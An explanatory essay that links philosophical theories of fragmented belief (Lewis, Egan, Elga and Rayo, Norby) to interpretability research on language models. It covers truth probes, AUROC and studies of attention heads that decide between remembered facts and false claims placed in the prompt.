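# Fragmented and Conflicting Beliefs Inside a Single Language Model

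## How one mind or one model can contradict itself

A person's beliefs are fragmented when different sets of them guide what the person thinks and does in different circumstances. Philosophers call these sets fragments, and they may disagree with one another. The idea was developed to describe people, but a related question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can contain several internal states that bear on whether a statement is true, and these states can conflict.

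The standard human example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's own life. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, and the three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis believed each of them but never their conjunction. He explained that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment contained all three beliefs. Once the fragments came together, he concluded that the street and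 the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes how such a person might behave. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If someone on the train asks, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the track run parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other. Each habit fits one of his beliefs, but no single map of Princeton accounts for all the habits.

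Language models show lapses that look similar to human ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, yet responded "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". That version of ChatGPT is long out of date. Egan describes a similar case in a woman, Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when somebody asks whether the name was Gretl. Lucille recognises an answer she cannot recall, whereas ChatGPT rejected an answer it could produce.

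Lewis also mentions in passing that the logician Belnap had discussed how to contain the effects of inconsistencies in the data bank of a question-answering computer. Belnap, he notes, declined to suggest that people and the computer might solve their similar problems in similar ways. A data bank has entries that one can look up, but a language model contains no list of sentences that it treats as true, so comparing it with Lewis requires knowing something about what it does contain.

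### From a text to the next token

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the system draws "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 in the next step. Repeating this process produces long answers. Models answer questions because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. A model's context is all the text it has when it answers, including what it has just produced.

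One run of the network, from input text to a prediction of the next token, is a forward pass. It begins by turning each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The vector then travels up through a stack of layers: 12 in some small models, 96 or more in large ones. Each layer works out an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Leaving out some normalising steps, the equations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) come to this for each layer:

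new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The feedforward part of a layer works on one position at a time. The attention part consists of several parallel heads, which are the only components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head compares the vector at the current token with the vectors at that token and the ones before it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The model processes the sentence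 from left to right, and the text up to "it" doesn't establish whether the word refers to the chicken or the road, because the sentence could still end in "too wide". Heads can bring in information about both, so the vector at "it" may carry traces of two rival readings.

After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that every component contributes directly to every logit because the residual stream is a sum.

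Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "True" and "False". One attention head adds 3 to the logit of "True", another adds 2 to the logit of "False", and nothing else affects either logit. The logits are then 3 and 2, and the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. (Real models rescale the vector just before computing the logits, which makes each head's contribution harder to calculate.) If the system always picks the more likely token, it will print "True" every time, and its answers will never show the second head's effect.

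Researchers can also apply the final conversion early, to the vector at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. A course page from Northeastern University gives the successive readings for "Miles Davis plays the" as "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The layers of one forward pass can thus produce different words, although this sequence looks more like gradual narrowing than conflict.

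### Probes, truth directions and AUROC

The logit lens shows which words a layer favours, but not whether the model represents a statement as true. To look for that, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations (the numbers in its internal vectors). The general method, described in a Stanford lecture (2025), is to pick a concept that might matter to the model's behaviour, train a classifier on the internal representations, and check its accuracy. For truth, the researcher writes a set of statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the model, and saves the vector at a chosen layer and position for each. Training leaves the model unchanged and finds one weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements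 that were not used in training.

The weights pick out a direction in activation space, the space of all possible vectors. It is a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it in the data the researcher used to find it. The definition has to mention the data, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers. The first happens to be larger the more a statement concerns places, and the second correlates with truth. A probe might use the first number as its score, or the second, or the second with its sign reversed.

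| Statement | True? | First number | Second number | Second number, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Madrid is in Norway | no | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Ice is hotter than steam | no | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Seven is an odd number | yes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks true statements above false ones. It is the share of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one has the higher score. Two true and two false statements make four pairs. With the second number as the score, the true statement scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. With the first number, Paris scores higher than both false statements and seven scores higher than neither, so the AUROC is 2 out of 4, or 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Reversing the sign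 of the second number makes the true statement score lower in every pair, so the AUROC is 0.

An AUROC of 0 therefore means that the ranking is perfectly reversed, which is very different from ignorance, because anyone who knows this can reverse it again to get a perfect ranking. Even an AUROC of 1 shows only that the order is right. If we add 10 to every score in the second column, the AUROC remains 1, but a probe that counts everything above zero as true will now classify all four statements as true.

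Suppose the researcher trains the probe on only two of the statements, the one about Paris and the one about ice. Either number separates them, so the training data don't favour the second. A probe that uses the first number will rank Madrid (false, with a score of 3) above seven (true, with a score of 1), which gives it an AUROC of 0 on those two new statements. The probe has only learned to recognise a topic, but its result makes it look as if the model had swapped truth and falsehood.

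### Where states can disagree

Conflict can arise between mechanisms within one forward pass, as with the two heads that pushed towards "True" and "False". It can also arise between layers, if a probe halfway up the stack classifies a statement as true but the final logits favour "False". A model may give conflicting answers about the same fact when it is asked an open question, asked a true-or-false question or offered a bet. Its answers may also change with the context, for instance when a misleading document comes before the question, or when an instruction gives the model a persona, a character to present. If developers train a finished model further so that it asserts something new, what it learned before may still shape its answers elsewhere.

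None of these cases exactly matches Lewis's. Lewis was one man, and on the train he could remember walking along the street that morning. Two separate conversations with a model share only its weights, the numbers fixed in training, unless someone copies text from one to the other.

### Outputs, encodings and beliefs

In all of these cases, people say that the model contradicts itself, but the phrase covers three different things. A model's outputs are inconsistent when it produces texts that cannot all be true. Its encodings are inconsistent when its activations encode a statement as true in one place or run and as false in another. Its beliefs are inconsistent when it has states that function as beliefs and those states conflict. Evidence for one kind of inconsistency is not by itself evidence for the next.

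Chance alone can produce inconsistent outputs. In the example with the two heads, a system that samples tokens at random will print "False" in about 27% of runs, with the same activations each time. Repeating the question many times partly guards against this. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and found that interfering material in the context cut its accuracy to 33.8%. Random sampling cannot plausibly explain a drop that large. The correct answer may have disappeared from the residual stream, or it may still have been there but been outweighed by information from the added text. The paper concludes that agreement across repeated attempts fails to reflect the model's "true belief state", which assumes that the model has one.

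A mismatch of scale can have the same effect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, even though the bet would be good at that probability. The study's results suggest that less capable models' answers under different framings can sometimes be read as expressions of one internal quantity, which the model converts into numbers differently each time, so the answers can conflict even when the underlying encoding is consistent. Such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. Consistent outputs also don't show that a model is consistent internally, since a model that always prints "True" may have a head pushing towards "False" on every run.

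Showing that a model believes something is harder than showing that it encodes it, and depends more on philosophy. A probe may have found something other than truth, such as the topic in the example above. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) argues more generally that a direction that predicts a label is not necessarily the concept the label names. Even if a probe does track truth, the model may not use that information. Norby notes in *Against fragmentation* that psychologists find the same thing in people, who may have a piece of knowledge active in memory and still not act on it.

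To continue a story in which the moon is made of cheese, a model has to keep track of what is true in the story. A novelist does the same without believing the story. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. If a model's activations mark a claim as true inside a story and false outside it, acceptance and divided belief would explain the difference equally well, and the activations alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

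Belief also does not obviously require an encoding that a probe could find. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use an access table to describe a divided mind. The table lists what information is available to an agent in each kind of situation, but not how the agent stores it. They borrow the example of a buyer who wants a book quickly and need not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. On that view, a model could have inconsistent beliefs even if no one ever found two conflicting encodings inside it.

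## Theories of fragmented belief and the charge that they explain nothing

Philosophers usually model a person's beliefs with a single object, such as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that the person has not ruled out, or a credence function, which gives each claim a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. They use that object to explain everything the person does out of belief. Egan recalls Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer, and on these models each person has only one map.

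Egan thinks everyday lapses show that a single map can't represent a person's beliefs. Explaining Lucille's "yes" to the name Gretl requires a high credence that this was the child's name, but explaining her failure to recall it requires a low one. He also describes a friend who was watching a film at home in a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The obvious explanation for this deliberate act is that the friend expected the computer to work, yet the friend already knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house.

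Egan argues that treating belief as a single object that contains contradictions gets the behaviour wrong. Lewis didn't act as if he thought the layout of Princeton was geometrically impossible, and it is hard to say how someone who thought that would act. He relied on one consistent map on Nassau Street and another on the train. Egan therefore adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that belief is more like an atlas, from which we select a map to guide our actions.

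An atlas alone is not enough, because a man who used Lewis's two maps in the opposite places would have the same atlas but point in different directions. The model also has to pair each map with the behaviour it guides. Pairing maps only with places and times is too coarse, and Egan illustrates this with an example adapted from Robert Stalnaker. Ron plays chess expertly while giving the people around him sincere but terrible advice about their own games, so one set of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his advice.

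Fragmented belief may not always be a fault. Egan suggested in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that creatures like us may need it, because our senses give us beliefs immediately and are not perfectly reliable.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo's access table is such a pairing, a function from elicitation conditions to states of mind. An elicitation condition is a type of choice situation, such as hearing a name and having to give an address. The state of mind for condition *c* can be a credence function, P*c*, which obeys the ordinary laws of probability. The information in a table may be false.

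Their main example is Jack, who has a neighbour he rarely sees. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. He could direct a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name at her door.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Given a name, asked for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
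| Given an apartment, asked for the name | Nothing relevant |

A table like this predicts what Jack will do once we know what he wants. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, state the rule: in condition *c*, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to P*c*. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU*c*(*a*) = Σ P*c*(*w*) × V(*a*, *w*)

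where V(*a*, *w*) is how good the result of the act would be in world *w*, and the sum runs over all the worlds. Suppose a quiz pays Jack $10 for a correct answer, takes $5 for a wrong one and lets him pass for nothing. Given Beatrice's name, he is 95% confident that she lives in 23-H, so answering is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = $9.25 and he should answer. Given only the apartment number, he has no better than a 2% chance with any name that comes to mind. Answering is then worth 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 5 = −$4.70, and he should pass. Both choices are rational on the active row, although no single credence function recommends both. For someone whose table has only one row, the rule is just standard decision theory.

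Elga and Rayo object to the alternative view that Jack has no belief about 23-H until the question prompts one. They ask what it was about Jack beforehand that made the answer come so quickly. If the reply is "nothing", then his memories are not part of his mental state. If the reply is that he had a memory which became a belief, we must still say which questions bring the memory back and which don't, which is the information an access table contains.

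The usefulness of the table depends on how we divide up the conditions. A table with one row for all questions about neighbours could not represent Jack's trouble. A table with a separate row for every questioner, hour and tone of voice could fit anything Jack did, but only by listing it. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to describe them reasonably systematically. They offer no formula for this trade-off, and they leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether theorists should judge tables by how fruitful they are.

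Elga and Rayo do not settle the matter by examining how the mind works internally, and the rows of their tables need not correspond to separate parts of the mind. They imagine a bar full of drinkers from different alien species with very different minds. Two drinkers could still have the same information available in the same condition, and their tables would show this.

Elga and Rayo attribute a belief to a person when her whole table, rather than any single row, predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. They leave vague how much is enough. Lewis and Stalnaker both worked at times with the idea that a person believes, or knows, whatever any one fragment contains. Elga and Rayo reject this idea because of a puzzle in which one has to find an English word ending in "MT". The answer is "dreamt". Someone who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to think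 of it, and on the row for that puzzle she has a low credence that it is an English word with that spelling. If any single row were enough for confidence, she would be confident both that it is and that it isn't.

### Why people miss the consequences of what they believe

Stalnaker's interest in fragments came partly from a problem about deduction. If we model a person's beliefs as a single set of possible worlds, anyone who believes P and believes that if P then Q must also believe Q, since Q is true in every world where the other two are. But people often miss such consequences. On Stalnaker's account, they may believe P in one fragment and the conditional in another, and not believe Q in either. They draw the conclusion only when they combine the two fragments.

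Logical truths are harder to handle, since they are true in every possible world and no fragment could leave them out. Elga and Rayo say that what a person lacks in such cases is information about how sentences work, for instance that "it is sunny and windy" can be true only if "it is sunny" is. One might try to do without fragments by allowing a single credence function to break the laws of probability, while still requiring it to respect obvious entailments. But suppose A1 obviously entails A2, A2 obviously entails A3, and so on up to A*n*. If credence never falls from one step to the next, then

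credence in A1 ≤ credence in A2 ≤ … ≤ credence in A*n*

and the person must also respect the entailment from A1 to A*n*, however hard it is to see. Many long proofs consist of obvious steps, so the requirement demands far more than it seems to. Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading the obvious steps over different rows of the table.

They illustrate the process with Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson, whom Moriarty has arranged to have offered a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

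((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Here S means that it is sunny, W that it is windy, & "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. He then looks at the left-hand part and realises that it is true exactly when it is sunny. In the same way, he finds that the right-hand part requires wind without sun. Each step gives him a small piece of information, which the model adds to every row of his table. By the end every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he turns down the bet. The model also treats each choice of what to think about next as a decision with an expected utility, so Watson can count as rational both before and after he sees the contradiction.

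Elga and Rayo's simple model may still set too high a standard for people. They report an example from Sinan Dogramaci about a card player who is thinking only of the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". The model requires the player's credence in "ace or heart" to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, a sum that many sensible players would not do at once. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a toy model. They also acknowledge a rival proposal by Skipper and Bjerring (2020), which does without fragments and restricts how a single credence function may change over time. Critics have since granted Stalnaker that minds are often fragmented and that mathematical knowledge is at bottom knowledge about language, but argued that his strategy still fails unless the fragmentation is extreme.

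*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of the same lapses, which attributes them to limits in how a thinker processes representations. In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed a chess player who doesn't realise that a move allows an easy checkmate. He agreed that the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance", and he thought fragments were a more promising explanation than the idea that the player gives some credence to an impossible situation in which the move is safe. But he called the picture of information stored in separate fragments "a crude simplification".

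### Fragments as structures in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, treat fragments as real structures in human memory that the mind can access independently. They oppose the theory that all our beliefs form a single web, in which every belief guides our thinking at once and a change to one adjusts the rest. In their theory, people normally revise one fragment at a time, and the mind checks for consistency only within a fragment. Having both P and not-P in the same fragment causes discomfort and triggers a revision, but the two can remain in separate fragments indefinitely. A person can also have copies of the same belief in several fragments and lose one copy without losing the others.

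Bendaña and Mandelbaum support their theory of fragmented belief with a range of experiments. A dog trained in one room to expect food when a bell rings will stop salivating at the bell if it repeatedly rings without food in a second room. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again without further training. The same happens with people. On their account, the second round of training changed only the fragment that was active in the second room.

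In another experiment, by Johnson and Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said there had been cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next said there had not. Ten minutes later, over 90% of the participants could recall the correction, but 90% still mentioned the paint or the gas when they answered questions about the fire. One wrote "Burning paint" when asked what might have caused the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original message and its correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. This conclusion relies on their stated assumption that using a claim in non-hypothetical reasoning is enough to make it a belief.

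Guessing provides a third kind of evidence. When people guess a figure twice, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, the average of their guesses is typically closer to the truth than either one, especially if they guess three weeks apart. If people drew on everything they knew each time, a second guess should only add noise. The result makes more sense if each guess draws on a different part of what they know, with its own errors.

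Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose rules for when fragments become active. On their account, we label each fragment with a heading, usually the place where we learned its contents. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café will remember it faster after a reminder of the café. If the mind finds no suitable heading, it searches under another noticeable feature of the situation, then in the most recently active fragment, and finally in the largest. If two conflicting fragments become active together, they merge, and the mind deletes or isolates the weaker belief. They describe these rules as speculative and suspect the truth lies somewhere between their theory and the web of belief.

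This theory could be false even if an access table predicted a person's behaviour perfectly, for instance if memory were one store with an unreliable search procedure. Bendaña and Mandelbaum count that as fragmentation if it limits access in the same way separate stores would, and admit they have no idea how to tell the two apart. Storing information in different parts of the brain may also not be enough for divided belief. Schwarz argues in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that if what we believe depends on what best explains our actions, the division must also show in behaviour.

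### Norby's objection

Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He takes a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about the streets of his town conflict as Lewis's did. On what Norby calls the classical view, people behave as if their beliefs were true. Magellan doesn't, because whichever way he gives directions, he goes against something he believes. A defender of fragments can amend the classical view to fit him:

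If you believe that p, you will be disposed to act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.

Norby asks what "active" means here. The only answer he can find is that an active fragment is one that is guiding your behaviour. But for a belief to guide your behaviour is, at least in part, for you to be disposed to act as if it is true. Put that in place of "active", and the law comes to this:

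If you believe that p, you will be disposed to act as if p is true whenever you are disposed to act as if p is true.

That is true of everyone and predicts nothing. We could rescue the law by finding out what brings beliefs into use. Psychologists know a good deal about this. For example, people remember something more easily if they have rehearsed it often, retrieved it recently or just received a hint. But Norby argues that the hints and rehearsal would then explain Magellan's behaviour, so we could drop the fragments.

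He also doubts that psychology will identify any fragments. There is good evidence that the brain has separate systems for knowledge of living and non-living things, but a picture of an octopus can activate someone's knowledge of octopuses without activating their knowledge of spiders. The two sets of beliefs would then count as separate fragments even though they belong to the same system.

A defender could adopt a weaker law, that if you believe p, you will act as if p is true in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that his tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation going, I go along with what you said until we finish talking. I have accepted that the tooth is gold without believing it, and the weaker law fits my acceptance as well as it fits any belief.

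The classical view can tell the two apart, because someone who really believed the tooth was gold would act on that belief in many different circumstances. But by the same standard, Magellan doesn't really believe what he seems to believe about the streets. Norby's challenge is to find a standard that counts Magellan as a believer but not the person in the gold-tooth conversation.

### Systematic tables and testable conditions

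Elga and Rayo cite Norby when they warn against dividing conditions too finely, and their demand for a systematic table partly answers him. They describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but describes a fat, beardless man to a police artist. Her table has one row for recognising faces and one for helping to draw them. Both conditions specify a task and leave out the answer she gives. After seeing her at two line-ups, we can predict what she will do at a third, and the prediction could be wrong. We would predict the opposite for a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones, although both witnesses are equally "confused about the beard".

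This answers the charge of triviality, but only by making a weaker claim. The table describes a pattern in the witness's behaviour without identifying what produced it, as Elga and Rayo intend. Anyone who thinks an explanation has to identify a cause will still side with Norby. Egan shares part of the worry. He argues that there must be some possible behaviour that it would be wrong to explain by beliefs at all, so theorists need limits on how freely they can add fragments.

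Bendaña and Mandelbaum can answer Norby more directly, because their rules for activation refer to rooms, reminders and recent use. They apply these rules to an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues, in which people memorised twenty everyday objects and later a second, unrelated set. Before learning the second set, some of them returned to the original room and answered questions about the first. When they later tried to recall the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first when recalling the second. People who learned the second set in a different room with no reminder made fewer errors, equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the reminder had reopened the first fragment, so the new objects went into it. The experimenters could identify the reminder without knowing what anyone would go on to recall,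 so "active" means more than "guiding behaviour".

Norby could still object that the room and the reminder are the whole explanation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that their rule about new environments follows from research on how memory depends on context. Their fragments are worth positing only if they predict more than the cues do. The theory does make such predictions, for instance that the contents of a fragment become available together and that people notice a contradiction only once both sides are active. But the mind can fall back on several other searches when a heading fails, so the theory could fit quite a few different results.

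Acceptance is a separate problem. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require a belief to have content that can be true or false, to take part in reasoning and to be something perception can cause. But I could also reason from the gold tooth during our conversation, for instance by concluding that the thief must have money. Requiring non-hypothetical reasoning helps, but someone then has to decide which reasoning is hypothetical. Bendaña and Mandelbaum tell readers who want a stricter notion of belief to replace "belief" with "information" throughout, which preserves the theory of memory but doesn't answer Norby's question.

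Elga and Rayo's way of attributing beliefs does better here. If the police later ask me to describe the man, I won't mention a gold tooth, and I wouldn't bet on one either. So my table predicts very little of what people expect from someone with that belief. The witness differs from me because she isn't setting aside a private view to get through the line-up, and she would presumably pick a bearded man even if a lot depended on being right. But because "enough" is vague, this standard gives no clear answer about some people.

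### Two tests

Norby's two arguments suggest two questions to ask when a language model seems to have divided beliefs. The first is whether we can say what activates each state without referring to the behaviour we want to explain. "The model denies the claim when its denying state is active" is circular. "The model denies the claim when the question asks for True or False" passes the test if it also holds for new questions and we don't need a separate condition for every wording.

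The other test is whether the state plays the role of belief rather than acceptance. A state that guides answers only while a story or an instruction calls for it looks like acceptance. A state looks more like belief if it also guides other tasks, for other purposes, and keeps doing so when the model has reason to drop any pretence. The tests can give different results. For example, I can easily say when I will talk as if the tooth were gold, even though I don't believe that it is.

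## A remembered fact against a claim in the prompt: rival answers in one forward pass

A prompt can contain a falsehood about something a model learned in training, followed by an unfinished sentence for which the model must supply the fact. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied 10,000 prompts of this kind, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model's training makes "Apple" a likely next word, but the false claim in the prompt makes "Google" more likely than it would otherwise be. The facts and their false alternatives come from CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study how models recall facts.

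Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in about 96% of the prompts. That alone is weak evidence of what the model believes, because the prompt opens with "Redefine" and Ortu and colleagues count "Google" as the correct continuation. A person who wrote "Google" here might only be accepting the claim for the sake of the exercise. More interestingly, both answers leave traces in the same forward pass.

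### Measuring what one head contributes

Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can take the vector that one head adds at the last position and convert it into logits separately from everything else. The model's final conversion uses one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the head's vector by the vector for "Google", number by number, and adding up the products gives the amount by which that head raises or lowers the logit of "Google". Ortu and colleagues do this for both answers and subtract:

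Δ = head's effect on the false answer's logit − head's effect on the true answer's logit

A positive Δ means that a head favours "Google" over "Apple", and a negative Δ means the reverse. The numbers below are invented, but the totals are about as large as those in GPT-2 small's final layer.

| Component | Effect on "Google" | Effect on "Apple" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
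| Head B | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 14.1 | 13.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

With a total difference of 1, "Google" gets about 73% of the probability the two words share. If we remove head B, the difference rises to 2 and Google's share rises to 88%. If we instead multiply head B's output by five, it contributes −5.5 to "Google" and −0.5 to "Apple". The totals become 10.6 for "Google" and 13.6 for "Apple", and "Apple" gets about 95%.

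"Apple" wins in that last case even though its logit has fallen, because head B lowers the logit for "Google" much more. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a third word with a logit above 13.6 would now beat both answers. In a real model, changing one head would also affect later layers, which this sum leaves out.

### Which heads favour which answer

In GPT-2 small's early layers, the two answers appear at different places in the prompt. The vector at "iPhone" already gives some support to "Apple", and the first feedforward layer roughly doubles that support. For subjects in the second sentence, the average logit of the true answer rises from 0.9 to 1.93. "Google" is strongest at the word "Google". Later, attention heads bring both answers to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. There both logits climb from below 1 to around 15, and the false answer's logit starts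 to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer.

A few heads account for most of this effect. Researchers label them by layer and number, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10. Heads L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favour the false answer, while L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true one and supply almost 70% of the network's total contribution against the false answer. These two heads attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, rather than to "iPhone", where the support for "Apple" starts. They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head does, but don't give "Apple" any unusual support.

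When Ortu and colleagues removed attention heads L10H7 and L11H10, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a much larger open model, raised its share from 30% to 50%.

A year earlier, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had tried something similar with capital cities. In each prompt they gave a country a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They paired 248 countries with every wrong capital, for almost 63,000 prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, the same kind of subtraction picked out a "memory head" that pushed the model towards the remembered city. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7, which reverses its effect instead of just removing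 it, raised answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

This head does not seem to deal with truth in general. Yu and colleagues found that the words it tends to promote are mostly geographical. When they applied the same multipliers to CounterFact, the model gave both the remembered answer and the prompt's answer less often, and produced more words that were neither. They also found that models gave the remembered capital more often when the country appeared frequently in the training data, and that larger models gave it more often than smaller ones, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

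### A brake on copying

L10H7 and L11H10 seem to favor the true answer in the iPhone prompt. They may suppress words that contradict what the model remembers, or they may suppress the copying of any word from earlier in the text. This prompt can't show which explanation is right, because the word to copy is also the false one.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads oppose only falsehoods or copying in general by putting the truth into the prompt. The prompt now states that Apple developed the iPhone, and the model completes the same sentence again. Strengthening the heads should make the correct answer less common if they oppose copying, but not if they oppose only falsehoods. In GPT-2 small, multiplying their attention by five brought correct answers below 90%, and multiplying it by ten brought them below 70%. Pythia-6.9B also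 fell below 70% at ten, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

The result supports the view that these heads suppress copying in general. Campregher and colleagues point out that McDougall and colleagues had already found that L10H7 suppresses copied words in various kinds of text. The effect is also specific to these heads, since changing random heads in the same layers made little difference with multipliers up to ten.

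Even if the heads don't promote the truth, strengthening them produced many true answers, partly because many of the prompts contain the true answer elsewhere. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name includes it, as "Microsoft Office 2007" includes "Microsoft". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the copied one. The invented sum would lead us to expect this, because once the copied word drops out, the next strongest candidate wins, whether or not it is true. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. In prompts without them, its factual answers rose from about 30% to about 40%, so recall probably accounts for more of that model's true answers.

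Some heads switch between favouring the true answer and the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Its Δ is close to zero when averaged over the whole dataset, so a search for heads with large average effects would miss it.

A second replication, by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that a model recalls correctly when no false statement comes first. Pythia-6.9B met this condition on 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 small met it on only 5,179, so nearly half of GPT-2's prompts may have had no remembered answer strong enough to compete. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts and repeated the experiments. In both models, attention still contributed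 more to the competition than the feedforward layers did, a few heads still dominated, and the heads that helped the true answer still did so by suppressing the false one. The claim that the true answer first appears at the subject failed in Pythia, and in GPT-2 it held mainly for products named after their makers.

GPT-2 and Pythia are far behind current models. Dotsinski and colleagues also tested a newer one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and found much less specialisation among its attention heads. One head clearly favoured the false answer, while several gave weaker support to the true one. Switching off the head that favoured the false answer, or multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most strongly favoured the true one, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. In Llama, the choice between answers may depend on more heads, or the method may fail to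 find the heads that matter.

They also showed how much the prompt's wording matters. In one version, the prompt still says that Google developed the iPhone, but then asks which company developed it instead of repeating the sentence for the model to complete.

| Prompt given to GPT-2 small | Factual answers | With L10H7 and L11H10 strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the unfinished sentence | 4.98% | 46.15% |
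| "Assess", then the unfinished sentence | 6.38% | 49.13% |
| "Fact Check", then the unfinished sentence | 3.39% | 32.12% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.02% |

Asking a question therefore increased true answers about as much as strengthening the two heads did. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages count only prompts where GPT-2 gave one of the two answers. With both changes, it gave some other word on about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, and the true answer on about 64% of all the prompts. "Fact Check" made the false answer slightly more common, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were assessing whether the claim was true.

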